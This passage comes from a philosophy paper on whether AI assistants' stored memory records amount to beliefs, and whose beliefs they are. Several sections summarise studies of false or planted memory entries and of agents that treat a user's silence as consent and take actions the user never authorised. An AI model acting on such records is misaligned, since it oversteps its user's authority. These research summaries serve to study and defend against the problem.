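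*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, a 2026 paper about consciousness, makes a more basic objection. It distinguishes a persona that persists, which users experience as one individual over many conversations, from a subject that persists. A subject persists only if one process inherits the consequences of what it did earlier. An assistant's apparent autobiography may instead come from old logs, profile fields, the developer's instructions and a fresh run of the model, and outsiders can edit the stored parts.

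How much this counts against the system depends on where its boundary lies. If the process is only the running network, the store is outside it and nothing is inherited. If the process includes the store, a note that Claude writes on Monday changes what it does on Thursday, which looks like inheriting a consequence. We can't use the criterion to settle whether the store is part of the system, because we have to decide that before applying it. Unlike human memory, the store can be edited from outside, but that concerns how secure the belief is more than who holds it.

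### The character as a mind

Few users think they are talking to an account. Congdon quotes Chalmers as saying that hundreds of people have written to him about an AI entity that emerged over weeks of conversation, often one they had named. A user who calls her assistant Aura will say that Aura knows about her diet.

Some evidence suggests that a model's characters have a basis inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and librarian, and averaged the models' internal activity for each role. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles close to the usual helpful assistant to fantastical ones. Other researchers found that a model's internal marker for whether a claim is true also depends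 on the character it is playing. If that holds generally, whether the system treats a record as true could also depend on the character.

Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates, a persona within one conversation and a persona that a model has across its conversations. The second has the same problem as the model itself, because the same helpful assistant persona talks to both Ana and her brother.

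Keeling and Street argue that characters plausibly have minds of their own. They assume Dennett's interpretationism without defending it, and add his notion of a real pattern. A pattern is real if describing it is more efficient than listing every physical detail, so a character has a mind if the most efficient way to predict the conversation includes attributing one to it.

They imagine a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* to see which characters pass the test. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her wish for order at court, but he can do as well or better by thinking about Roberta, who wants an enjoyable game and has ideas about what a queen would do. Roberta's mind also explains what she does when she drops the role to discuss the rules. The two players' minds explain everything that four minds would, so the queen and the bard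 don't have minds.

Keeling and Street then look for something that could play the assistant as Roberta plays the queen. They argue that the network is a poor choice because several models may contribute to one character, and a network on its own has no unified psychology. The user isn't a good choice either. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball he names Wilson, whose opinions come entirely from Chuck. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, nothing about the ball would make the two agree about what Wilson thought. An assistant is different, because two people who disagree about whether it will recommend pork can ask it. Keeling and Street find no player behind the character, so they conclude that the mind plausibly belongs to the character itself. The character could survive a change of model if the new model can carry on the part, as the Dread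 Pirate Roberts of *The Princess Bride* survives a change of pirate.

Records extend this argument beyond a single conversation, but they also suggest that one entity may play several characters, which the argument doesn't rule out. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to reply as a grumpy French chef. The chef leaves out the chorizo too, although Ana has never told him anything. Either he acquired a belief about her diet the moment he appeared, or the belief belongs to whatever plays both characters. If an actor keeps nuts out of every scene because he knows a colleague is allergic, we attribute that knowledge to the actor, not to each of his roles. Keeling and Street argue persuasively that a bare network isn't such an actor. But a system with years of records about one user is more unified, and it seems a better candidate than either character for holding the belief about Ana's diet.

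### The character as make-believe

A fictionalist agrees that we can talk sensibly about what the assistant believes, but denies that this makes the belief real. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, because on most theories of meaning a speaker needs suitable intentions, conventions or connections with the world. On this view, people who treat the sentences as meaningful are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character, rather than being deluded, and they can learn about the world from the game. Similarly, someone who says that the Italian town of Crotone is on the arch of the boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but a listener still learns where the town is.

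On the fictionalist view, "the assistant believes that Ana is vegetarian" is true within the fiction, and Ana can still infer from it that the software will probably leave meat out of her dinner. A fictionalist and a realist can therefore make the same prediction about what the assistant will do.

They differ over whether we could do without the talk of belief. We can describe Italy's shape with a map and coordinates and lose nothing, so calling it a boot is clearly a pretence. Keeling and Street hold that talk of the assistant's beliefs has no comparable replacement, because predicting a reply from the network's calculations is hopelessly complex. If they are right, and if this kind of usefulness is enough for belief, fictionalism is wrong to treat the assistant's beliefs as mere pretence. A representationalist would accept neither argument without looking inside the network. Mallory leaves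 room for this, since he restricts his claim to the chatbots of his time and separates the question of whether a chatbot's words mean anything from whether its network represents anything. A fictionalist about Aura's remarks could still think that the system has a true belief about Ana.

### Replacing, copying and exporting

Moving the records is a way to test the candidates, because text is easier to move than much of the rest of the system. The table shows which entity would hold the belief under each view in three cases.

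| Candidate | The model changes, the records stay | Two assistants receive copies | Another company's assistant receives the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A new holder | One holder, if both use the same model | A new holder |
| Single run | No standing belief | No standing belief | No standing belief |
| Conversation thread | The same holder, if the conversation continues | Two holders | A new holder |
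| System behind the account | The same holder with a new part | Two holders | A new holder |
| Character | The same holder, if the new model can play the part | Two holders, or one character in two places | The same holder only if the part survives the move |

The first column describes a common situation. Companies update their models, and GPT-5's routing can change the model between two messages. The new model may use the same text very differently, as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did with users' health facts in the tests by Feng and colleagues. If a company replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a dispositionalist should say that the system gained many beliefs about its users' health, although nobody had edited a record.

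*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) divides an agent's identity into its stored variables (such as memory slots), the commitments that actually constrain its behaviour, and its description of itself. After the replacement, the stored variables would be the same and the assistant would probably still introduce itself by the same name. But its working commitments could have changed greatly, so its claim to be the same assistant would be weak evidence that it is. Natangelo (2025) proposes a broader test of whether a language model remains the same interlocutor over time, the Narrative Continuity Test, which covers memory, lasting goals, self-correction, stability of style and meaning, and continuity of role. Stored records help mainly with memory and role, and the other criteria depend heavily on the model.

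Notes files for coding agents are routinely copied, since a team or an organisation can give the same Claude Code file to many agents. Suppose two agents start with copies of a file that says a deadline is Friday. A manager tells one of them that the deadline is now Monday, and it corrects its copy. The two agents now disagree, so it is hard to maintain that they are one believer. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* asks which of two copies would be the original. That question hardly matters for belief, because two people can read the same notice and each come to believe it. If both agents read a single shared file, the correction reaches both, but they are still two readers.

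Gemini's import feature is a real example of export. If Ana uses it, her old assistant still has its records, and Gemini has a summary that the old assistant wrote. This resembles testimony. When a friend who knows about Ana's diet tells a new friend, both of them then believe it, and nobody supposes that a single belief has moved from one to the other. The answer would be less clear if Gemini received every record word for word, Ana closed her old account, and the new assistant behaved just like the old one. But a summary leaves things out, and the import doesn't carry over the old model or its search software.

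Replacement and export both give old text to a new model, but the system's belief can persist only through replacement. Replacement keeps the store, the search and Ana's dealings with the account in place, while export keeps only the text, which doesn't hold a belief by itself.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's beliefs can be partly outside the body. They describe Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she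 recalled it.

Their reason is the parity principle. If we would readily count a process as part of thinking had it happened in the head, then it is part of thinking wherever it happens. Otto's entry explains his walk just as Inga's memory explains hers. They point to three features of Otto's case that keep the claim from covering every book in the library: he uses the notebook constantly and seldom acts without it where it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he accepts what he reads automatically. They also consider a fourth, that he endorsed the information in the past.

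For an assistant, the answer depends on which part stands in for Otto. If the model is Otto, the records are his notebook, and they meet the three conditions only in part. Claude Code's notes meet the condition of constant use, since the start of their index is loaded in every session. Memory that relies on search is available only when the search finds the right record, so a request for help planning a picnic may not retrieve a recorded allergy. Acceptance is, if anything, too automatic, since Chao and colleagues found that models often went along with an outdated fact when a question assumed it.

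If the whole system is the candidate believer, the store is already part of it, so there is no need to argue that the mind extends to the store. Clark and Chalmers had to argue that a mind could reach beyond the skull because everyone already agreed that there was a believer inside it. The system has no such boundary, and engineers built the store, the search and the model to work together. Asking whether the store is outside the system is a little like asking whether Inga's long-term memory is outside Inga. Their conditions are still useful for measuring how well the store works.

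The comparison is also weak because Otto would still be a person with wishes, habits and a great many beliefs if he lost his notebook, which only adds to the beliefs he already has. A model without Ana's records has general knowledge but nothing that ties it to her, and it isn't clear that it has beliefs at all. The store can't give a system beliefs unless the rest of the system is of the right kind, and Bradley's example of a memory file attached to a giant lookup table shows why the parity principle can't settle whether it is.

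### The user as the one who believes

Ana doesn't need a record to believe that she is vegetarian, but she may need one to have beliefs about what her friends eat. Suppose she often gives dinners, has told her assistant about everyone's diet over the years, and no longer tries to remember the details. The assistant has a record that her friend Marta doesn't eat shellfish. Does Ana believe this when she isn't thinking about Marta?

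Ana meets the condition of constant use if she asks her assistant before every dinner. Easy access depends partly on how the information got into the system. In tests by Feng and colleagues, even Claude often failed to recall what a user had mentioned only in passing, whereas Otto can find a page in his notebook just as easily if he wrote it while talking about something else. Ana also loses access if she opens a chat that doesn't use her memories, as Otto does if he leaves his notebook at home.

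Careful users will fail the condition of automatic acceptance. If Ana has learned that assistants make mistakes, she may text Marta before buying prawns, and then she is using the record as a hint. If she cooks what the assistant proposes without checking, her case is much closer to Otto's. But Otto reads the entry itself, while Ana reads a reply that a model composed, perhaps from several records and a guess.

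For many records, there is no case for saying that the user holds the belief. Ana's assistant may have recorded that she prefers short answers, though she has never read that record or thought about it. The assistant acts on the record and she doesn't consult it, so the system is the only serious candidate for holding this belief.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, look at a related kind of reliance. They define belief offloading as the use of external resources to form a belief, to maintain or retrieve one, or to revise one. It differs from storing a phone number because a belief commits the person who has it and guides what she does. An interaction with an AI system counts if it meets three conditions:

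- Uptake: the person comes to believe something partly because of how the AI presented or recommended it.
- Formation: she reasons or acts on it.
- Integration: the belief lasts and goes on guiding her in other settings.

In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a language model where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket. He keeps shopping there and in time comes to see himself as part of its smart clientele, though he might have chosen a cheaper shop on his own. The paper is conceptual, and the example illustrates the definition but doesn't show how often this happens.

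Guingrich and colleagues link their account to Clark and Chalmers, but the newcomer isn't much like Otto. The assistant caused his belief about Waitrose, but after integration the belief is in his own head, and he would keep it if the assistant vanished. Ana's reliance on the record about Marta falls under the part of Guingrich and colleagues' definition that concerns maintaining and retrieving beliefs. If the assistant vanished, she would no longer know what Marta eats. Only a case like hers supports the idea that the user's belief is partly in the record.

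### Causing a belief and being part of one

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think even the argument from Otto's case rests on a mistake, the "coupling-constitution fallacy." An object can constantly and reliably affect a person's thinking without being part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a long calculation, but the pencil doesn't do the mathematics. By the same reasoning, the notebook causes Otto to form a belief about the museum each time he reads it, and before he reads it he believes only that the address is in the notebook. They add that marks on paper have only the meaning people give them, while thoughts have meaning of their own.

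Clark replied that the notebook counts, if it does, because its entry plays the role for Otto that a memory plays for Inga, and that he never argued from mere connection. Constant use and easy access matter because the entry couldn't play that role without them. Inga's neurons also count because of what they do together with the rest of her, even though no single neuron believes anything about 53rd Street.

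Retrieval systems show why Adams and Aizawa have a point and why the three conditions are needed. When Ana asks for a restaurant, her assistant may retrieve the record of her diet from its store and a restaurant's menu from the web. Both enter the same context as text and shape the reply. If being retrieved and used were enough for belief, the assistant would already believe most of what is on the web. But the menu is one page among millions, and the assistant may never use it again and can compare it with other pages before relying on it. In contrast, the assistant keeps the diet record for Ana, consults it whenever food comes up and normally takes it as true. These differences are matters of degree, so a company handbook that an agent consults on every task would be a borderline case. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes retrieval as a form of semantic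 memory, meaning memory for general facts.

The objection is more troubling for the user than for the system. Ana can easily be said to believe only that her assistant can tell her what Marta eats, and to find out when she asks. Clark and Chalmers rejected the matching description of Otto because he reaches for his notebook as unthinkingly as Inga remembers, so the extra step is needless. Whether Ana consults her assistant that unthinkingly depends on her habits. If she wonders what Marta eats, decides to ask, waits for the reply and considers whether it sounds right, the description with the extra step is accurate.

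Otto's notebook has no beliefs, so only Otto could hold the belief. An assistant might have beliefs, and if it does, Ana's reliance on it is more like relying on a husband who remembers everyone's diet. Clark and Chalmers allowed that in an unusually close couple, one partner's beliefs might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto. The husband would believe that Marta avoids shellfish, and Ana might believe it too by relying on him.

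## Whose belief it is when someone else wrote the record

If Marta's husband knows that she avoids shellfish, he has heard it from her or seen her refuse it, and has judged it to be true. An assistant can have the same information in its records without having judged it. The user may have typed the entry, her employer may have supplied it, or the software may have copied it from a stranger's email. If the system uses all of these entries in the same way, are they all equally its beliefs?

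### Descriptions and instructions

Some records can't count as beliefs, whoever wrote them. Philosophers still use an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) to separate beliefs from other attitudes. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, distinguishes them by how each man would correct a mismatch between his list and the basket. The detective would change his list, and the shopper would change what is in his basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* places believing, suspecting and expecting on the detective's side, and desiring, wishing and hoping on the shopper's.

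"Ana is vegetarian" works like the detective's list, so if Ana eats salmon every week, the record is wrong and the software ought to change it. "Don't bring up Stan again" works like the shopper's list. If the assistant mentions Stan, the mistake is in its reply, not in the record.

OpenAI counts both of these as preferences, along with statements such as "I live near San Francisco". By direction of fit, only the instruction about Stan is a directive, while the statements about diet and home can be false and so are candidates for belief. The San Francisco statement contains no request, so it changes restaurant suggestions only because the system already tries to be useful and can infer that someone who lives there will want to eat nearby.

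Software can turn the instruction into a description of Ana by storing it as "Ana doesn't want to hear about Stan". If she and Stan make up, the description becomes false, while the instruction is only out of date. A system could believe the description and still mention Stan, or obey the instruction without representing anything about Ana's feelings. People also use descriptions to give instructions. A user who says "I'm a beginner" is probably asking for simpler explanations.

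Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject the use of direction of fit to define belief and desire. There is some reason for caution, since a stubborn person can go on believing that a friend is honest however badly that belief fits the evidence. But we can sort records without defining belief, by asking whether a mismatch would be a fault in the record or in what the system did.

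### Who writes the records

Ana can ask the assistant to remember her diet or type it into her memory summary, but users seldom make such requests. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 84 of the 2,050 saved memories (4%) followed a message that explicitly asked for one. ChatGPT wrote the rest unprompted. The researchers looked for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed indirect requests, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

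Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the system's own entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. About half contained psychological information, and their example is an entry saying that a user fears failure, particularly in career decisions. She may have told ChatGPT that she was afraid of failing, in which case the entry records what she said. But if she only asked several times whether to change jobs, the model inferred the fear, and she may not know that it did.

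Developers and employers mostly write directives. A company's notes file for its coding agents may set rules for naming files, though it may also contain facts, such as where the test server is. Employers can also influence records without writing them. According to OpenAI, owners and administrators of ChatGPT workspaces manage the supported memory settings, so they partly decide whether an employee's chats leave records.

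Outsiders can write records too, because ChatGPT's memory may draw on connected email and files. A caterer could mistakenly list Ana under "no dietary requirements" in an email, and the error could reach the store. Someone could also plant a false statement. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends different levels of trust for items from a user, a tool or the agent's own reflection.

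### A false entry about being a doctor

Suppose Ana works in insurance and is tired of being told to see a doctor. She opens the assistant's memory summary and adds "Ana is a doctor". The assistant starts answering her health questions in clinical terms and stops telling her to see a doctor. A month later she asks what "systolic" means. The week after that, she asks for help with a job application that lists eleven years in insurance and no medical training.

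On the simplest account, an entry that plays the role of a belief in the system is the system's belief, whoever wrote it. People get many of their own beliefs from others. The woman from Porto can't remember being born, and believes she was born there because her parents told her, but we would still call the belief hers. She could have doubted her parents, but people don't always get that chance. In experiments by Elizabeth Loftus and others, some adults came to remember getting lost in a shopping centre as children, although it had never happened. The false belief was still theirs, even though someone else had planted it.

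Clark and Chalmers treat a mistaken notebook in the same way. Their character Otto relies on a notebook for his memory, and they imagine a twin whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street instead of 53rd. The twin walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that he believes the museum is there.

On this role view, the system believes that Ana is a doctor once the entry plays the same role as its other factual records. The belief is false, and Ana caused it by lying. Her question about "systolic" should make the system less sure, and the job application should make it give up the belief. A false entry planted by an outsider would also be the system's own belief, just as a fraud victim believes what the fraudster told him, even though we blame the fraudster for it.

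The entry might not play the role of a belief. If the software treats a user's edits as final, the assistant may keep writing for a physician even when the job application is in its context. The entry then works as an instruction to write in a certain way, and evidence about Ana's career is irrelevant. She may have intended that, even though she phrased the entry as a description. A dogmatic person can also hold on to a belief against the evidence, but normally notices the conflict and tries to explain it away.

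### Whether the believer must have endorsed it

It may seem unfair to attribute a belief to a system when Ana slipped the sentence into its store and the system never judged whether it was true. Clark and Chalmers considered a condition that would exclude such cases. They noted that Otto had consciously endorsed the information in his notebook, and that it was there because he had endorsed it.

Clark and Chalmers doubted whether belief requires past endorsement, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without endorsing them. They also asked whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had put in his notebook, but didn't settle the question. Requiring endorsement makes a belief depend partly on its history. They noted that one could drop this condition and consider only how the person uses the information now, which leads back to the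 role view.

Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, argues that ordinary human memory doesn't meet the condition either. People store what is relevant to them, whether or not they accept it. Someone can remember a rumour about a colleague for years without ever having believed it. When people recall something, other mental processes determine whether they trust it, partly by judging where it came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. ChatGPT's saved memories are similar in one respect. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by Dash and colleagues, the system can save details that might be useful in future conversations, a criterion closer to relevance than to endorsement.

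Michaelian considers revised conditions, in which a person stores information according to its relevance and decides whether to accept it when she retrieves it. He finds even these incomplete, because human memory also reconstructs what it stores. If belief required acceptance on retrieval, the system would have no belief about Ana's profession until the model received the entry and accepted it. But by the same standard, the woman from Porto would have no belief about her birthplace while asleep.

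A defender of the endorsement view could answer that a standing belief is a readiness to accept the information when it comes up. A system that accepts nearly everything it retrieves would then have a standing belief in nearly every record. Models tested by Chao and colleagues often went along with outdated facts, so for many current systems this version of the view would give almost the same results as the role view.

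Requiring endorsement at the time of writing makes more of a difference. When the software reads Ana's chats and writes "Ana is vegetarian", a model has summarized the evidence, which is as close to endorsement as the system gets. When Ana types "Ana is a doctor", knowing it is false, no part of the system assesses the entry, so it would be nobody's belief. Under this requirement, the system's own conclusions would count as its beliefs more clearly than anything users enter, even though Ana knows more about her diet than a model that has read her recipes.

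On this version, the system first has occasion to judge the entry when the job application comes up, and it should then reject the entry. That would fairly describe cautious software that sets new entries aside until it has checked them, but it fits Ana's assistant badly, because the assistant has relied on the entry for a month. If a new colleague gave Ana clinical answers for a month because her name badge read "Dr", we would say he believed she was a doctor, even if he had never thought about it.

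### Believing only that the user said so

Perhaps the system believes only that Ana said she was a doctor. That belief is true, and the job application doesn't change it. The application is relevant to whether what she said is correct, and a good assistant would ask her about that.

*Eywa* (2026) presents a memory built on this distinction. It saves the original words of a conversation before it stores any facts a model extracts from them, so the system can check what supports each fact. Such a record shows that a source made a claim, but not that the claim is true. If a user says something false or sarcastic, the memory can preserve the remark and who made it, but cannot check whether the remark is true.

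This report view attributes too little belief to Ana's assistant. When the assistant leaves out the advice to see a doctor, it acts on the claim that Ana is one. Her saying so would lead to that reply only if the assistant also assumed she was telling the truth, and someone who accepts both normally believes what follows from them. A friend fooled by the same lie would believe both that Ana was a doctor and that she had said so.

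The view also requires the system to know who said what, and many systems lose this information when they write a record. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested for this loss by inserting claims into 50 records of customer-service tasks to make 350 pairs of histories. The user stated the claim in one history of each pair, while in the other it came from another source, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never took it up. For example, "The user lives in Seattle" could come from the user or from someone else's report, and the memory might read the same either way.

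One study tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories with each of seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system at least sometimes gave a claim more authority than its source allowed, for example by storing the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. In the one exception, the system stored none of the claims that lacked the user's backing. On average, systems stored 26.0% of such claims and gave too much authority to 17.8%, or about two-thirds of those they stored.

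The loss affects how models act. When the researchers gave seven models such records without source labels, the models took an action the user hadn't authorised in 50.3% of cases on average. But the loss isn't inevitable. When Zhan and colleagues told the systems to keep the inserted claims, the share with too much authority was 55.8%. When they also told the systems to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed, the share fell to 9.9%, and the systems still kept just as many claims. In a separate test of a complete system, automatic source labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero and hardly affected how many legitimate tasks it completed.

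*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) takes a similar approach, modelled on human source monitoring, and stores each item's origin and role along with its content. Such a system could believe that Ana said she was a doctor while suspending judgement about whether she is. If the file reads only "Ana is a doctor", the system has no record on which to base the more modest belief that she said so.

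### How much a source should count

A system that keeps track of its sources still has to decide how much to trust them. *Nous*, the experimental memory that stores probabilities, judged reliability from wording, so false statements that sounded authoritative scored 0.96 on average. Singh therefore capped the score by source:

reliability = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

A very confident sentence from a website that the system trusts at 0.2 now scores 0.2, the most any sentence from that site can score. Hesitant wording can still lower the score.

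In a simulation, Singh established a belief with four statements from trusted sources, then supplied up to 50 false statements from a source with a trust level of 0.2. The capped memory kept the original belief in every trial. Singh also tested three other memories: one kept the newest claim, one went by majority, and one relied on wording alone. With 50 false statements, all three ended up with the false belief in every trial.

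The reason is that, with only two possible answers, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds in favour of what it states by r / (1 − r). At a reliability of 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so each repetition makes the false claim less probable. At 0.5 the factor is 1, and repetition has no effect. Above 0.5 each repetition makes the false claim more probable, and Singh found that the protection failed close to this point.

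The same arithmetic shows a flaw in the method. A report from someone who knows nothing about Ana's job is as likely to be right as a guess, so it should not change the odds. But in a choice between two answers, *Nous* treats a source trusted at 0.2 as usually wrong and moves its belief toward the other answer. This probably helps explain why average accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when Singh sent true corrections through a source trusted at 0.3.

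Singh's results also depend on invented data and on trust levels he assigned by hand. If a trusted tool passes on text from an untrusted source, the text needs to keep its original low score. Without that, the false claims succeeded every time. He describes the necessary tracking but hasn't built it.

In the doctor case, the cap would probably favour the lie. Ana's edit comes from the owner of the account, presumably one of the system's most trusted sources. If the evidence against it is a letter from her insurance company in her connected email, that letter comes from an outsider and might count for very little. A single trust level for each source doesn't account for what the source can know or what it stands to gain. Ana is the best authority on whether she wants to hear about Stan and a very good one on her diet. She is less reliable on her medical qualifications, because a false claim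 gets her the answers she wants.

### What the user and the system have established

The entry could belong to Ana and the system jointly, rather than being the system's belief or evidence for one. On Robert Stalnaker's influential account, a claim is, roughly, common ground in a conversation if everyone taking part accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, believes that the others accept it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. Nobody has to believe the claim itself. For example, two colleagues may keep calling a guest's partner her husband to avoid a long explanation, though both know that the couple never married.

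On this view, Ana's edit offers the system a premise, and the entry records that they both treat her as a doctor. The system may begin to doubt the premise when she asks about "systolic" but still keep to it for the moment. After reading the job application, it should raise the matter with her. It shouldn't change the premise without telling her, because she would keep relying on a premise they no longer shared.

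The idea of common ground fits entries that users request or type. It also fits instructions, even though they are neither true nor false, because two parties can agree that one of them won't mention Stan. It doesn't fit most of the saved memories that Dash and colleagues examined. Ana can't share a premise she has never heard of, so an entry that the software wrote without her noticing isn't common ground until she sees it and lets it stand. Text written by an outsider is even further from being common ground.

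In October 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and New York University published *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, which tests whether personal agents can distinguish what they know about a user from what they and the user have established. The paper draws on work by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who argue that a remark enters common ground only once the speakers have given enough evidence that they understand and accept it. This definition is easier to test than Stalnaker's because a researcher can look for the evidence in the conversation.

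The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down future cold sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in one version of the history and moves on without responding in another. Weeks later, a sales pitch arrives. The agent should decline it if she accepted the arrangement and ask her if she didn't. A pair of histories counts as a success only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

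None of four language models scored above 0.23 with any of four kinds of memory software. They did no better when given the whole conversation history instead, scoring between 0.03 and 0.14. In those full-history tests, 71% of the errors occurred even though the relevant exchange was available. Adding the text of the assistant's proposals to one model's Mem0 memory, without noting whether the user had accepted them, raised the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out from 26% to 53%.

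DeepSeek-Flash scored 0.04 with only the text of the proposals, 0.43 when it was also told which ones the user had accepted, and 0.73 when it could also reason before acting. So a model can use the distinction between a proposal and an agreement fairly well when it is in the record, but seldom works it out on its own.

Chen and colleagues also examined two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the ignored proposals that remained in the agents' memories, 86–100% were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Ana could therefore end up with something like the doctor entry without lying. If the assistant offered to treat her as a medical professional from now on and she replied by asking about the weather, a later session might begin with a record that she is one.

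Many of the scenarios concern permission to act, so they are better evidence about instructions than about beliefs. The conversations were also invented, and most of the models were small and inexpensive, so the best current models may do better. Real users are often less clear than invented ones. In WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, users gave no response to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. The agents in the study treated implicit acceptance and no response much alike.

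As a remedy, the researchers added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. They also added a check before any consequential action. With one kind of memory software, these changes raised the Qwen model's score from 0.21 to 0.51 and cut its unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%. An entry in the ledger is common ground in a fairly full sense, since it records acceptance by both parties, but it doesn't show whether what they accepted is true.

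### Deleting the entry

The removal of Ana's false entry could be forgetting, correction or interference, depending on whose belief it was, who removed it and why. The table shows which it is on each view in three cases: Ana deletes the entry without explaining, the software removes it after reading her job application, or the software drops it to save space.

| Whose belief it was | Ana deletes it | The application leads the software to remove it | The software drops it to save space |
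|---|---|---|---|
| The system's, because of its role | Interference, though it removes a false belief | Correction | Forgetting |
| Nobody's, until the system endorsed it | The end of an unchecked suggestion | Rejection on first examination | Loss of a suggestion, not of a belief |
| The system's, but only that she said so | Interference with a true belief | A mistake, since she did say so | Forgetting |
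| A premise that both accepted | Withdrawal, which needs no evidence | A breach, unless it tells her | Forgetting by one party |

Ana's deletion gives the system no reason to change its belief, which supports the role view's description of it, though that description may seem harsh when she is the one putting the facts right. The next time the model runs, nothing in the context shows that the deleted sentence was ever there or that it was false. If she types "I'm not a doctor" into the correction field instead, the system receives new testimony that it can weigh against the old, and the change is a correction on nearly every view. On the report view, the system would now believe that she has said both that she is a doctor and that she isn't.

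The distinction between correction and interference hardly arises when the record is an instruction. If Ana deletes "Don't bring up Stan again", she is withdrawing an order she was always free to withdraw. She needs no evidence to do so, and the system loses no fact about the world, except perhaps that she once didn't want to hear about Stan.

Deleting the doctor entry might not permanently remove the belief. For a month the assistant wrote to Ana as it would to a physician, and those chats remain in her history unless she deletes them too. A background process that reads them could again infer that she is a doctor and save a new entry. This time the system would have written the entry itself, and the only evidence for it would be replies the system wrote because it had accepted her lie.
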